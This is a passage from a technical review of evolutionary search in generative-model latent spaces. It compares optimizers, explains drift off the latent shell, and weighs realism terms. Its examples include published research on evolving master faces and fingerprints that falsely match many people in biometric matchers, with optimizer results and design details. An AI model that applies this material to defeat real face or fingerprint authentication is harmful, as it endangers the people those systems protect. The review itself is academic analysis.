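In 512 dimensions, each generation's 22 scores provide little information about the covariance matrix's 131,328 distinct entries, so the default learning rates for the matrix shrink roughly in proportion to $1/n^2$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. At these rates, CMA-ES needs about 1,200 generations (20,000 evaluations) to replace 63% of its starting matrix in 100 dimensions, and about 23,000 generations (half a million evaluations) in 512. The evolution path can speed this up considerably when one direction matters far more than the rest. Without that speedup, the runs of up to 10,000 generations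 by Charity and colleagues were still long enough to learn the shape of the search distribution, but a typical search in 512 dimensions is too short.

The full matrix also takes memory and computing time that grow with the square of $n$. DiagonalCMA avoids this by learning only one width for each latent number, so it can't represent which numbers should change together. LM-MA-ES, the limited-memory version, keeps a short list of directions instead of the whole matrix, and its memory and computing time grow only as $n \log n$.

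### The alternatives

Random sampling is the baseline for all of these methods. It draws codes from a fixed distribution and keeps the best one. An optimizer is worth using only if it finds a better code with the same number of evaluations.

Genetic algorithms were the usual choice for searches that used living neurons to score images. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) describes XDream, which combines a genetic algorithm with a generator to find images that strongly excite neurons in macaque visual cortex. A genetic algorithm mixes the numbers of two good codes, which works well if each number contributes independently but can produce a worse code if quality depends on particular combinations.

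Differential evolution takes the difference between two latent codes in the population, scales it, and adds it to a third. The resulting code replaces an existing one if it scores higher. The steps shrink as the population gathers around good codes.

Particle swarm optimization can outperform CMA-ES, as it did in 2018, when it gave Roy and colleagues their best fingerprint templates. Their search was over 120 numbers that described a template directly, rather than over a latent code, and it started from 75 good prints. The swarm may have done better because it could develop each print separately, while CMA-ES has to start from a single center.

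Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to all the scores so far. The model predicts the score of an untried code and how uncertain that prediction is, and the algorithm uses both to choose which code to evaluate next. This suits problems where each evaluation is a laboratory experiment and only a few hundred are possible. In its standard form, the model becomes slower with every result and less reliable as the number of dimensions grows. Neither of the two large comparisons described below included Bayesian optimization.

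### Eleven optimizers against three face matchers

*Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf, 2021) searched for a single face that matches as many people as possible. It used StyleGAN, a GAN that turns 512 latent numbers into a realistic face. A public photo collection provided one photo each of 4,038 people for the search and 1,711 others for testing. Each optimizer ran five times against each of three face matchers, with 26,400 evaluations per run. The table gives the percentage of people matched by the face with the best training score from the five runs.

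| Optimizer | Dlib, test | FaceNet, test | SphereFace, test | Dlib, training | FaceNet, training | SphereFace, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 4.73 | 9.94 | 6.78 | 5.78 | 9.69 | 7.60 |
| Differential evolution (DE) | 5.67 | 11.87 | 13.68 | 7.08 | 12.29 | 14.12 |
| LSHADE-RSP (DE variant) | 8.30 | 15.20 | 11.52 | 10.09 | 15.90 | 15.73 |
| IMODE (DE variant) | 6.06 | 12.04 | 11.52 | 7.70 | 12.36 | 11.64 |
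| NGOpt (selects an algorithm automatically) | 12.71 | 15.20 | 16.37 | 14.04 | 16.62 | 17.24 |
| CMA-ES | 16.32 | 16.43 | 15.49 | 18.17 | 16.75 | 16.84 |
| lq-CMA-ES | 6.12 | 12.57 | 9.82 | 7.38 | 13.10 | 9.31 |
| ACM-ES | 17.61 | 14.50 | 16.84 | 18.09 | 16.00 | 16.67 |
| LM-MA-ES | 17.97 | 16.96 | 16.96 | 18.27 | 17.12 | 17.39 |
| LM-MA-ES + LQ filter | 16.67 | 14.91 | 17.42 | 18.87 | 16.60 | 17.79 |
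| LM-MA-ES + Success Predictor | 21.56 | 16.60 | 17.60 | 22.43 | 17.36 | 17.51 |

CMA-ES beat random search and all three forms of differential evolution on every matcher, in both training and testing. Its lead varied widely between matchers. In the Dlib test, it matched nearly twice as many people as LSHADE-RSP, the best form of differential evolution in that test, but in the FaceNet test it led by only 16.43% to 15.20%.

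Of the algorithms related to CMA-ES, only lq-CMA-ES clearly failed, doing worse than LSHADE-RSP in all six columns. It fits a simple formula to past scores and uses the formula's predictions in place of some real evaluations. ACM-ES and the LQ filter also use predictions, but only to choose which candidates to evaluate. They did much better, so lq-CMA-ES probably did badly because it treats predictions as scores.

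LM-MA-ES was the best method without a helper model in all six columns, but in training it led the runner-up by only 0.10, 0.37 and 0.15 percentage points. Its test leads were larger (1.65, 0.53 and 0.59 points), but a match rate of 17% among 1,711 people has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Shmelkin and colleagues report the best of five runs and no spread between runs, so we can't conclude from the table that LM-MA-ES finds better faces than CMA-ES. A safer reason to prefer LM-MA-ES is that it needs less computation.

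A budget of 26,400 evaluations allows 1,200 generations of 22 candidates. With default settings, CMA-ES would have replaced only about 5% of its initial covariance matrix in that time. Unless a few directions dominated the search, CMA-ES did well here without adapting much to the shape of the space.

### The Success Predictor

The "Success Predictor" is a small neural network that predicts which latent codes will score well, before the compute-intensive steps of generating and matching a face. It trains during the search on up to 5,000 recent candidates, labeled by whether they scored in the top 5%. In each generation, LM-MA-ES draws 1,000 codes instead of 22. The network rates them all, and the algorithm picks 22 at random, favoring those with high ratings. Only these 22 go to the face matcher, so the number of evaluations stays the same.

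This raised the test result on Dlib from 17.97% to 21.56%, the largest improvement over plain LM-MA-ES of the three tests. The result rose by 0.64 points on SphereFace and fell by 0.36 points on FaceNet.

The design of the filter may limit its effect. The network rates each code between 0 and 1, and a softmax function converts the ratings into selection probabilities. A code rated 1 is therefore only about 2.7 times as likely to be selected as a code rated 0. Even if the network gave 1 to the best 50 codes and 0 to the other 950, only about one in eight of the 22 selected codes would come from the best 50, compared with one in 20 without the network.

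In *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf (2022) also tested the predictor on three newer matchers and on RFW, a second, more ethnically diverse dataset. They evolved sets of nine faces and measured the share of people each set matched. The table gives the change in that share, in percentage points, from adding the predictor to LM-MA-ES.

| Matcher | First dataset, no separate test | RFW, training | RFW, test |
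|---|---|---|---|
| Dlib | +0.70 | +3.36 | +5.15 |
| FaceNet | +1.74 | +0.53 | +2.75 |
| SphereFace | +1.01 | +1.01 | +0.64 |
| MagFace | +0.19 | +0.48 | −1.28 |
| ElasticFace-Arc | −0.40 | −1.14 | +0.19 |
| ElasticFace-Cos | −0.02 | +0.18 | +0.13 |

The predictor helped most with Dlib, as it had for single faces on the first dataset. With the three newer matchers, it never raised the result by as much as half a point. It requires no extra evaluations, so it may be worth trying, but most of the success of these searches came from LM-MA-ES itself.

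### Searching 4,096 dimensions with 3,000 images

Experiments on living neurons allow far fewer evaluations, with 1,000 to 3,000 images in a session of 20 to 40 minutes. The generator commonly used in this field takes a latent vector of 4,096 numbers. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, looked for the optimizer that works best under these conditions.

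Wang and Ponce first used units inside image-recognition networks as stand-ins for neurons. The fitness was the unit's response to the generated image, sometimes with random noise added to imitate the variability of real neurons. Twelve optimizers each had 3,000 evaluations per run. They divided every result by the highest response any optimizer obtained from the same unit. CMA-ES averaged 0.699 and DiagonalCMA 0.677, well ahead of the other ten. Random search averaged 0.139.

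A second round compared three versions of CMA-ES with the genetic algorithm that earlier neuron experiments had used. CMA-ES obtained responses 96% higher than the genetic algorithm's without noise, 52% higher with moderate noise, and 46% higher with strong noise. The three versions performed about equally well overall, but DiagonalCMA took 6.6 seconds per run while standard CMA-ES took 97 seconds.

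Wang and Ponce found the same advantage when they ran both approaches on neurons in two monkeys. They did 14 paired experiments and excluded two in which neither optimizer clearly raised the firing rate. In the other 12, the version called CholeskyCMA ended with firing rates 44% higher on average than the genetic algorithm's, close to the 46% from the simulations with strong noise. The sample is small, but the agreement suggests that simulated units are useful for choosing an optimizer before experimenting on animals.

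### Why CMA-ES did well

The covariance matrix can't be the explanation. In standard CMA-ES, the ratio of the cloud's largest variance to its smallest was only 1.0027 at the end of a run, so the cloud was still almost perfectly round. In DiagonalCMA, which adapts faster, the ratio was 1.12. The default learning rates are tiny in 4,096 dimensions, so the matrix changes very little in 75 generations.

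Wang and Ponce instead credit a match between the search and the generator. In this latent space, some directions change the image a lot, but most hardly change it. Moving along an ineffective direction doesn't affect the score, so selection doesn't act on it and the search drifts at random. Along effective directions, selection can push consistently one way. Among the 800 most effective directions, the searches on network units traveled farther along those that changed the image more, with a correlation of 0.74. The evidence from the monkeys is weaker, with a correlation of 0.32 compared with about 0.2 for searches guided by pure noise.

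The other part of their explanation is about the size of the steps. In this generator, multiplying a latent code by a constant mostly changes the image's contrast. The pattern depends on the code's direction, so the angle between two codes predicts how different their images look. The codes get longer as a search proceeds, and a step of a given length turns a long code through a smaller angle than a short one. The step size $\sigma$ fell only from 3.0 to 2.3, but the average angle between codes in the same generation fell from 90 to 29 degrees. The search therefore moved from broad exploration to fine adjustment without $\sigma$ having to shrink much.

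To test this account, Wang and Ponce built SphereCMA, which has no covariance matrix. It keeps every code at a fixed length and reduces the angle between codes on a preset schedule. Averaged over all conditions, it scored about 7% higher than CholeskyCMA. This is good evidence that a search in this space does not need to learn a covariance matrix. However, the whole advantage came from the tests without noise, and with strong noise SphereCMA did slightly worse than DiagonalCMA. Since real neurons are noisy, SphereCMA may not improve the experiments they designed it for.

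The explanation also depends on this generator. In a generator where a code's length affects more than contrast, longer codes could distort the image, as in the fingerprint search, instead of helping the search settle. SphereCMA fixes the length at 300, while a random code from a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions has a length of about 64.

### Choosing by dimension, budget and noise

Standard CMA-ES is a sensible first choice when there are around 100 latent variables and tens of thousands of evaluations, which are enough for it to estimate how the variables interact. Particle swarm optimization is worth trying alongside it if there are many good starting points.

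With several hundred latent dimensions, LM-MA-ES gives similar or slightly better results than CMA-ES with less computation. With thousands of dimensions and fewer evaluations than dimensions, estimating the full covariance matrix mostly doesn't help, and DiagonalCMA does about as well while running much faster. This speedup matters only if the scorer is fast, because when each evaluation takes a minute, the optimizer's own running time is negligible.

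Noise reduces the differences between optimizers because it scrambles the ranking of candidates they all depend on. Hansen notes that the usual step-size rule doesn't find nearly optimal steps when the fitness is very noisy. A larger population generally makes CMA-ES more robust and less likely to settle on a poor local solution, but each generation then requires more evaluations. Users who can run enough evaluations can restart the search several times, increasing the population each time.

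When each evaluation takes a lot of time or resources, it may be better to replace the scorer with a predictive model during the search. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes the need for many repeated measurements as a limitation of genetic algorithms that use a live brain to score images, and instead optimizes images against a neural network that predicts brain responses. The search can then run as long as the researchers like, but it may exploit errors in the network, so they still have to test the final images on the brain.

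### Do stronger optimizers find more exploits?

Evolutionary search clearly finds stronger master faces than random sampling does. Every match with a stranger is an error by the matcher, so a stronger master face is one that matches more people. The best evolved face matched 21.56% of Dlib's test subjects, compared with 4.73% for the best random face.

When the score is a proxy for the quality the designer wants, a stronger optimizer can find better objects, objects that better exploit flaws in the score, or both. The outcome depends on which kind scores highest among the objects the generator can produce. This problem mostly disappears in the experiments on neurons, because the researchers want to maximize the neural response itself.

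The face experiments show little sign that stronger optimizers overfit to the people in the training data. On Dlib, random search lost 1.05 percentage points between training and testing, and LM-MA-ES with the Success Predictor lost 0.87. The optimizers evidently found weaknesses that also apply to new people. The capacitive fingerprint evolved for the strictest setting lost most of its matches on new people, but that search used training data from only 360 people.

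Limiting the search to a weak optimizer would do little to prevent it from exploiting a scorer. On FaceNet, random search alone found a face that matched 9.94% of the test subjects, at a threshold meant to accept about 0.1% of strangers.

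## What happens when the search leaves the codes the generator was trained on?

A generator turns any vector of the right length into an object, even if the vector is unlike the codes used in training. *Sample-Efficient Optimization in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (Tripp, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, 2020) defines the feasible region as the part of the latent space that holds virtually all of the latent prior's probability. Training fits the generator's output to real data only in this region, so searches that leave it tend to return poor or invalid objects.

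### Ordinary codes lie on a shell

The length of a code is its distance from the origin, and the square of the length is the sum of its squared entries:

$$\|z\|^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_d^2$$

If each entry of a code comes from a standard Gaussian, its square has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. The entries are independent, so the squared length of a code with $d$ entries has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. For the fingerprint generators, with $d = 100$, about 95% of ordinary codes therefore have a length between 8.6 and 11.4. These codes occupy a thin shell around the origin, and the shell's thickness stays almost the same in higher dimensions. With $d = 512$, about 95% of codes have a length within 1.4 of 22.6.

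A code with all 100 numbers equal to 3 has a length of 30. Its squared length of 900 is about 57 standard deviations above the average for randomly drawn codes. A single number that large is not that unusual, since nearly one random code in four contains at least one number beyond 3 or −3, but no random draw will ever contain 100 of them.

Almost no codes fall inside the shell either. The Gaussian's density is highest at the origin, but there is so little space nearby that a randomly drawn 100-number code has less than a one in ten trillion chance of being shorter than 5. Blending two codes moves the search into this region, since the midpoint between two ordinary 100-number codes has a length of only about 7. Leśniak, Sieradzki and Podolak (2018), in *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models*, point out that blends can give unrealistic results because training almost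 never samples there.

### How a search drifts off the shell

Standard CMA-ES has no mechanism for keeping the search on the shell. If it starts at the origin with a step size of 1, its first candidates are ordinary draws from the prior. If the fitness is pure noise, as it effectively is when no candidate matches anyone, the center's squared distance from the origin grows by about 20 per generation, assuming the default population of 17 and an unchanged step size. After five generations the center is about 10 from the origin, and the candidates around it have a length of about 14. Their squared length is seven standard deviations above the prior's mean, even though longer codes did not score better. If longer codes do score better, the search leaves the shell faster.

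The center can also be too short. Averaging several codes cancels much of their length, so after one such generation the center's length is about 4.4. A user who decodes the center instead of the best candidate is giving the generator a code shorter than almost all those it was trained on.

Bontrager and colleagues' published algorithm also has no step that keeps the codes near the prior, so the average latent value in some of their distorted prints could end up more than three standard deviations from the prior's mean. If the prior was a standard Gaussian, such a code is at least as far from the origin as a code of 100 threes, because the average of the squares can't be smaller than the square of the average.

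Bontrager and colleagues argue that the distortion isn't necessarily a problem, since software still found around 20 minutiae in each evolved print. This is weak evidence of realism, because the search rewarded matches in VeriFinger, which uses minutiae. An image without any could hardly have scored well. The minutiae count does rule out pure noise, in which the software found none, but an image can have plenty of ridge endings and still look wrong to a person or to a program that screens for fakes. That may not matter to an attacker, as long as the sensor and the matcher accept the print, but it would matter to someone who wants synthetic fingerprints as test data.

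### Invalid molecules and gaps in a VAE

This failure is easier to count in molecule generators, because a program can check whether an output is a possible molecule. Many write molecules as SMILES strings, in which letters stand for atoms. *Automatic chemical design using a data-driven continuous representation of molecules* (2016) warned that an ordinary autoencoder may leave large "dead areas" in its latent space that decode to invalid strings. It used a VAE because the VAE's penalty encourages the training examples to fill the space. Searches in the VAE's latent space still returned many invalid strings.

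To find out why, Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design*, took the codes of training molecules, added noise of about 1%, 10% or 50%, and decoded each code 500 times. The share of valid molecules fell as the noise grew and was lowest for codes that Bayesian optimization had chosen. The decoder also produced a lot of methane when the codes were far from the training data. SMILES writes methane as the single letter C, the most common character in the data, so the decoder may output "C, then stop" by default. Methane is a valid molecule but useless as a drug, so a validity check has the same weakness as a count of minutiae.

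To avoid these gaps, they trained a classifier to predict whether a code would decode properly, and had the search multiply the improvement it expected from a code by that probability. More than 80% of the codes then decoded to "drug-like" molecules, compared with less than 5% before. But "drug-like" here means only a valid string of about five characters or more, and the number of distinct new molecules rose much less. Better evidence is that the average new molecule moved from the 11th percentile of the training data to the 79th on a standard measure of drug-likeness. This method needs a large set of labeled codes (they used about 235,000) and a second network, which can itself be wrong. A discriminator or the decoder's uncertainty can serve a similar purpose inside the fitness function.

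Even the typical length of a code is less clear for a VAE than for a GAN. In *Match the Geometry Before the Surrogate*, Průšek, Novozámský and Šroubek (2026) encoded 249,455 molecules with a VAE that has 256 latent dimensions. A draw from the prior has a length of about 16, but the centers of the encoded clouds had an average length of 7.98. These figures are compatible because training adds random noise to each center before decoding, and if the clouds together match the prior, that noise accounts for the difference. A search therefore has two plausible shells, one at each length. Průšek and colleagues use the inner one, but caution that their measurements don't guarantee it is the best place to search.

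### A face generator that can draw cars

StyleGAN has several latent spaces that can be searched. Its original input, $Z$, is a Gaussian vector of 512 numbers. A small network converts this into another 512-number vector, $W$, which normally goes to all 18 layers that draw the image. A search can also give each layer a different vector, for a total of 9,216 numbers. This extended space is called $W^+$.

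Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, used gradient descent to look for codes that would make a StyleGAN trained only on human faces reproduce given pictures. They got no reasonable results in $W$. In $W^+$, where a code consists of 18 independent vectors, they could reproduce faces well, and cats, dogs, paintings and cars a little less well. The training still mattered, because the method failed on a network with random weights.

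The Gaussian shell doesn't apply to $W$ or $W^+$, because a network has reshaped the distribution. The usual substitute is the distance from the average face's code. When the search started at that average, the codes for faces ended up about 31 away from it, cats 71, dogs 75, cars 83 and paintings 104. Blending the codes of two faces gave good faces in between, but blending those of two cars failed. Blends between different classes showed the outlines of human faces. Abdal and colleagues conjecture that the early layers still produce a face and the later ones paint over it.

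Distance from the average separates faces from cars but not intact faces from damaged ones. Faces with the eyes, nose or mouth removed had distances between 35 and 40, and the generator reproduced the gaps instead of filling them in. A face turned on its side had a distance of 47. Any limit loose enough to accept unusual real faces would probably accept some of these too.

In LVE, the generative prior therefore depends on where the search enters the network as well as on the training data. Abdal and colleagues had a target picture and a gradient for every step, so their result shows which images $W^+$ contains, but not how easily a gradient-free search could find them by varying 9,216 numbers. Still, a designer who moves from $Z$ to $W^+$ to get higher scores gives up much of the restriction that was the reason for using a generator.

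### Boxes

The simplest remedy is to limit each latent number to a range, such as −3 to 3. In high dimensions, this restricts the search much less than it seems. The code of 100 threes is still allowed, since it is a corner of the box defined by these limits, and a code drawn uniformly from the box has a length of about 17. Narrowing the range to −1 to 1 reduces the length at the corners to 10, but excludes practically every ordinary code, since all 100 numbers would have to lie within one standard deviation of zero.

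Some researchers fit the box to data. *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) sets its size from the 99.5% quantile of the encoded training examples. This gives a sensible width, but Moss, Ober and Diethe (2025) argue in *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS* that no box can single out the shell. In one molecular VAE with a 128-dimensional latent space, they found 95% of a sample of 5,000 encoded training molecules inside a shell only 0.06 thick.

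The space between the shell and the corners can attract a search. In *Search at the Cost of Sampling*, Fan, Doumont and colleagues (2026) decoded a single direction at several lengths with Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose codes have 16,384 numbers. At the typical length of 128, the picture of a dog on a leash looked good. Shorter codes gave too little detail, and longer ones gave overexposed, overly sharpened images. They also report that programs that screen molecules can give spuriously high scores to poor outputs from codes off the shell. Bayesian optimization makes this worse because it tends to pick points along the edge of the box.

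### Projection to the shell

Projection rescales every code to the typical length before decoding it:

$$z \;\rightarrow\; \sqrt{d}\,\frac{z}{\|z\|}$$

The search can then change only the code's direction, so it loses control of anything that depends on the code's length. Fan and colleagues argue that this matters little for molecules, because many codes decode to the same string and at least one of them usually lies on the shell. The argument is weaker for images, where changing the length can visibly change the picture.

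Projection can also slow CMA-ES down before it has found anything good. After projection, all codes in the same direction produce the same object, so the search can drift outward without lowering its score, and longer codes turn less with each step, as in the neuron searches. Průšek and colleagues avoid this with GeoWalk, a method that moves along the sphere itself. After a phase of random sampling, it turns the best code so far in a random direction, by an angle that shrinks on a fixed schedule from 34 degrees to 9, and keeps the new code only if it scores higher.

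The measured benefit of projection is mixed. In a test with 30 evaluations per search, Průšek and colleagues compared searching the shell with searching the box, using the same kind of statistical model for both. When the optimizer chose from a random set of candidates, the shell did better on 9 of 11 molecular tasks. When the optimizer used a gradient method to find the point that scored best under the model, the shell had no advantage. The way an optimizer proposes candidates can evidently matter as much as the region it searches.

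### Truncation, penalties and restarts

Truncation pulls a code toward the average. In StyleGAN the usual formula is $\bar w + \psi(w - \bar w)$, where $\bar w$ is the average code and $\psi$ is a number below 1. With $\psi = 0.7$, a code 71 units from the average moves in to about 50. This generally gives more regular images with less variety. But truncation doesn't restrict a search that can choose $w$ freely, because the search can propose a code far enough out to cancel the shrinkage. Truncation limits the search only if the search acts on $Z$ and truncation comes afterward, or if something else caps the distance.

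A length penalty leaves the code alone and lowers its fitness. The form matters. Penalizing long codes in proportion to their squared length pulls the search toward the origin, which is as unfamiliar to the generator as the far outside. It is better to penalize unlikely lengths. Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, describe a method called norm-aware optimization, which blends codes along paths that keep the squared length probable under its chi-squared distribution. The same quantity can go into a fitness function:

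$$\left(\tfrac{d}{2} - 1\right)\log \|z\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2$$

With 100 latent numbers, this value peaks at a length of 9.9. A code of length 12 loses about 4 points from the peak, and one of length 30 loses about 292. The designer has to decide how many points one more matched person is worth, because the search will accept a long code for a few more matches if the penalty is too weak, and give up good codes for a typical length if it is too strong. The penalty also helps with fingerprints by breaking ties. When no candidate matches anyone, CMA-ES ranks the codes by how typical their lengths are, which counteracts the random drift.

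Restarts use the prior without changing the fitness function. The designer runs many short searches with a small step size, each starting from a new draw from the prior. Random drift takes about 25 times as many generations to cover the same distance at a step size of 0.2 as at 1, because the number of generations scales with the inverse square of the step size. But each search explores less and may stop before it reaches a good solution that takes many generations to find. Restarts also don't prevent a search from leaving the codes the generator was trained on, since consistent selection in one direction moves the center of the search much faster than drift does.

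### A typical length does not make a typical code

Projecting the code of 100 threes onto the shell gives a code of 100 ones. Its length is now 10, but it is still very unusual. Its numbers sum to 100, while the sums of ordinary codes have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10.

Bodin and colleagues tested such codes on a diffusion model and a flow-matching model, which both turn random noise into an image in steps. When they rescaled ordinary random codes to the most likely length, the images stayed realistic. Codes of the same length with all entries equal did not produce a proper image, and neither did the code at the peak of the Gaussian's density.

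The all-ones code fails even though its direction is as likely as any other under a standard Gaussian, which is equally dense in every direction. Distance from the training codes doesn't explain the failure either, because in high dimensions a new random code is also far from all of them. The generator can handle new random codes because they share statistical features with the training codes, such as a mix of positive and negative numbers, and it has come to depend on some of these features. In a diffusion model, each number belongs to a place in the image, so a constant code is a flat field where the network was trained on noise. A GAN that mixes all its inputs in the first layer might handle the same code without trouble. The features a particular network needs are hard to list, and Bodin and colleagues instead recommend standard statistical tests of whether a code's numbers look like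 Gaussian draws.

A search can also build its codes by combining ordinary ones. Willis, Duckworth and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models*, draw a few seed codes from the prior and search over the weights used to combine them, with the squared weights adding up to 1. For any weights fixed in advance, the combination has exactly the distribution of a fresh draw. However, the search reaches only mixtures of its seeds, so with three seeds it explores just two dimensions. Adding seeds widens the search but weakens the guarantee, because the optimizer picks the weights after seeing scores. With 100 seeds and weights of either sign, the search could again move in any direction in a 100-number latent space, including toward the all-ones code.

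### When the best answer lies outside

All of these remedies assume that the feasible region contains a good solution. Tripp and colleagues show how this assumption can fail, using a VAE trained on pictures of squares, none covering more than 400 of the 4,096 pixels. The task was to find the shape with the largest area, which is a completely filled picture. Because the VAE had only two latent dimensions, they could check a grid of codes from −3 to 3, and none produced anything close to a filled picture.

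"Sample-Efficient Optimization in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models via Weighted Retraining" proposes retraining the generator during the search, so that the region of codes it was trained on moves too. Newly found examples join the training data, and high-scoring examples get more weight. In the molecule experiments, the top 1% of the data got about 35% of the weight. The goal was to maximize a score based on how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water. With 500 evaluations, the median best score over five runs was 5.65 with a fixed generator, 5.95 with weighting alone, and 21.20 with weighting and retraining.

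The best molecules were all extremely large, and earlier work had reported that larger molecules score higher on this measure. Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato consider maximizing it chemically undesirable and include it only to allow comparison with other methods. Retraining let the search reach much higher scores by shifting the generator toward high-scoring molecules, which also removed the limit the original data had placed on optimizing the wrong objective.

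## Does adding a realism term to the fitness function help?

A realism term is the part of the fitness function that rewards a candidate for looking like real data. Unlike length penalties and projection, which act on the latent code, it scores the object generated from that code, usually by reusing the GAN's discriminator. The published comparisons are small and researchers judged most of them by eye, but in all of them the term removed much of the visible distortion that an unrestricted search produces. It does little about objects that look right but still get the wrong score.

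### Weights, thresholds and trade-off curves

Let $R(G(z))$ be the realism of a generated object and $S(G(z))$ its score. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

$$S(G(z)) + \lambda R(G(z))$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how many points of score one unit of realism is worth. A hard threshold instead rejects every candidate whose realism is below a limit and ranks the rest by score alone. A two-objective search keeps score and realism separate, and discards a candidate only if another is at least as good on both and better on at least one. The surviving candidates form a trade-off curve, and the designer chooses among them afterward.

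The four fingerprints in this table are invented. The score is the number of people matched, and realism runs from 0 to 1.

| Print | People matched | Realism | Total, λ = 20 | Total, λ = 50 | Total, λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.1 | 92 | 95 | 110 |
| B | 70 | 0.6 | 82 | 100 | 190 |
| C | 48 | 0.7 | 62 | 83 | 188 |
| D | 40 | 0.9 | 58 | 85 | 220 |

Print A has the highest fitness when $\lambda$ is below 40, B when it is between 40 and 100, and D when it is above 100. Print C doesn't have the highest fitness at any weight, although no other print beats it on both objectives. A threshold of 0.65 would select C, and a two-objective search would keep all four. The scores don't determine which answer is right, so the designer has to decide how much distortion is acceptable.

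A threshold can also stall the search. If nearly every candidate in a generation fails it, CMA-ES has almost nothing to rank. A similar problem occurs when none of the candidate fingerprints matches anyone. One remedy is to rank the failed candidates by how far they miss the threshold.

### What a discriminator's output means

A discriminator seems a natural choice for $R$, since its training task was to tell real images from generated ones. But its output depends on the generator it trained against. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, start from the output of an ideal discriminator for a fixed generator:

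$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_d(x)}{p_d(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Here $p_d(x)$ is the density of image $x$ among real images and $p_g(x)$ is its density among generated ones. The output therefore measures how common an image is in the real data relative to the generated images. Suppose smudged prints are 2% of the real data and 1% of the generated images, while clean whorls are 10% of the real data and 30% of the generated images. If the images within each group are equally likely, a smudged print gets 0.67 and a clean whorl gets 0.25. The whorl scores lower because the generator makes too many clean whorls, not because it is less realistic.

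For a perfect generator, the discriminator's output is always 1/2, so adding it to the fitness would not change how candidates rank. In practice, discriminator outputs contain some useful information. Azadi and colleagues used a discriminator to filter a GAN's samples, accepting each with a probability that rose with the estimated ratio of real to generated data density. On a toy dataset of 25 clusters, the share of points that fell close to a cluster rose from 70% to 90%. On ImageNet, the filter raised the Inception Score, which rewards recognizable and varied images, from 62.36 to 76.08.

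These results don't transfer directly to LVE. For the ImageNet test, Azadi and colleagues first trained an extra layer on top of the discriminator, using 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. According to *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), filters of this kind rely heavily on a near-optimal discriminator, which is hard to guarantee. The filter also chose among ordinary samples, whereas a search with a realism term looks for codes that raise the discriminator's output. Because the discriminator is a learned scorer, the search can exploit its errors as well as those of the original scorer.

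In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) ran the discriminator of StyleGAN3, a later version of the StyleGAN face generator, on the photographs it had trained on. Although all of these images are real, their scores rose steadily with brightness and were higher for redder images and lighter skin. A small group of unusually red pictures scored highest. Raters labeled none of the faces they saw from the top 100 as Black, while Black faces were the largest group in the bottom 100. In a second set of photographs, men with long hair scored lower than men with short hair. A face search that used this discriminator as its realism term would tend toward bright pictures of light-skinned people, whatever the main scorer rewarded.

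An alternative is to use features from a neural network to measure how close an image is to real examples. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) defines such a realism score for single images, and the score doesn't depend on which images the generator tends to produce. It can be very inaccurate where real examples are sparse, and a search may well end up in those regions.

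### Searches with and without a discriminator

Neumann, Pyromallis and Alexander (2018) made an early comparison of these forms in a GAN's latent space in *Evolution of Images with Diversity and Constraints Using a Generator Network*. They evolved images of faces and butterflies to have extreme values of simple visual features such as hue, saturation and symmetry. They expected the generator to make a face from any 100-number code, but the unrestricted search produced abstract images.

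They then tried three ways to keep the images realistic. Including the discriminator's output in the fitness function worked best, but the search could then hardly change the images. The average hue of the faces could vary only from 0.084 to 0.128 on a scale of 0 to 1. Limiting how far CMA-ES could move the latent code preserved realism less well, and discarding images that failed a realness threshold stopped CMA-ES from making progress.

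The form of the fitness function may explain part of this. The search minimized the feature value multiplied by the absolute value of the discriminator's output, which is 0 for the most realistic images. The product is close to zero whenever an image is rated as highly realistic, so a search can do well without lowering the feature value.

Neumann and colleagues therefore added a cut-off. The discriminator's output affects fitness until the image is realistic enough, and after that fitness depends only on the feature. Unlike discarding images below the cut-off, this still lets the search rank them. The range of hue grew about tenfold, to between 0.034 and 0.489, but the faces at the high end looked less realistic. The published formula can't be quite what they ran, because it sets the realism factor to zero once an image passes the cut-off. The whole product would then be zero, leaving nothing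 to optimize.

Galatolo, Cimino and Vaglini (2021), in *Generating images from caption and vice versa*, searched the 512 latent numbers of StyleGAN2 for images that match a caption and look real. Their system, CLIP-GLaSS, scores each image on its CLIP similarity to the caption and on the discriminator's loss, which is low when the discriminator classifies the image as real. It uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that keeps a set of solutions with different trade-offs between the two objectives. They also searched BigGAN, which generates many kinds of object, but used CLIP alone because BigGAN's developers had not released the discriminator.

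Galatolo and colleagues ran some captions with and without the discriminator and rated the results by eye. For "the face of a blonde girl with glasses", the face generator did well either way. The discriminator mattered more when the caption didn't suit the generator. Given "a blue car in the snow" and no discriminator, the face generator drew a man in a blue sweater in the snow, and the church generator added a car-shaped blue blob to a church. The researchers conclude that the discriminator improves image quality, but the searches without it came closer to captions outside the generator's subject. The discriminator removed distortion by keeping the search to faces or churches, so it helps only when the designer wants one of those.

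The most detailed ablation comes from Roziere, Rakotonirina and colleagues (2020), in *Tarsier*. Tarsier sharpens enlarged photographs. It uses a GAN that takes a small picture and 27,600 noise numbers, which users normally set to zero, and it searches the noise with DiagonalCMA. The fitness is a weighted sum of three terms:

- an image-quality score from Koncept512, a network trained on people's ratings of photographs
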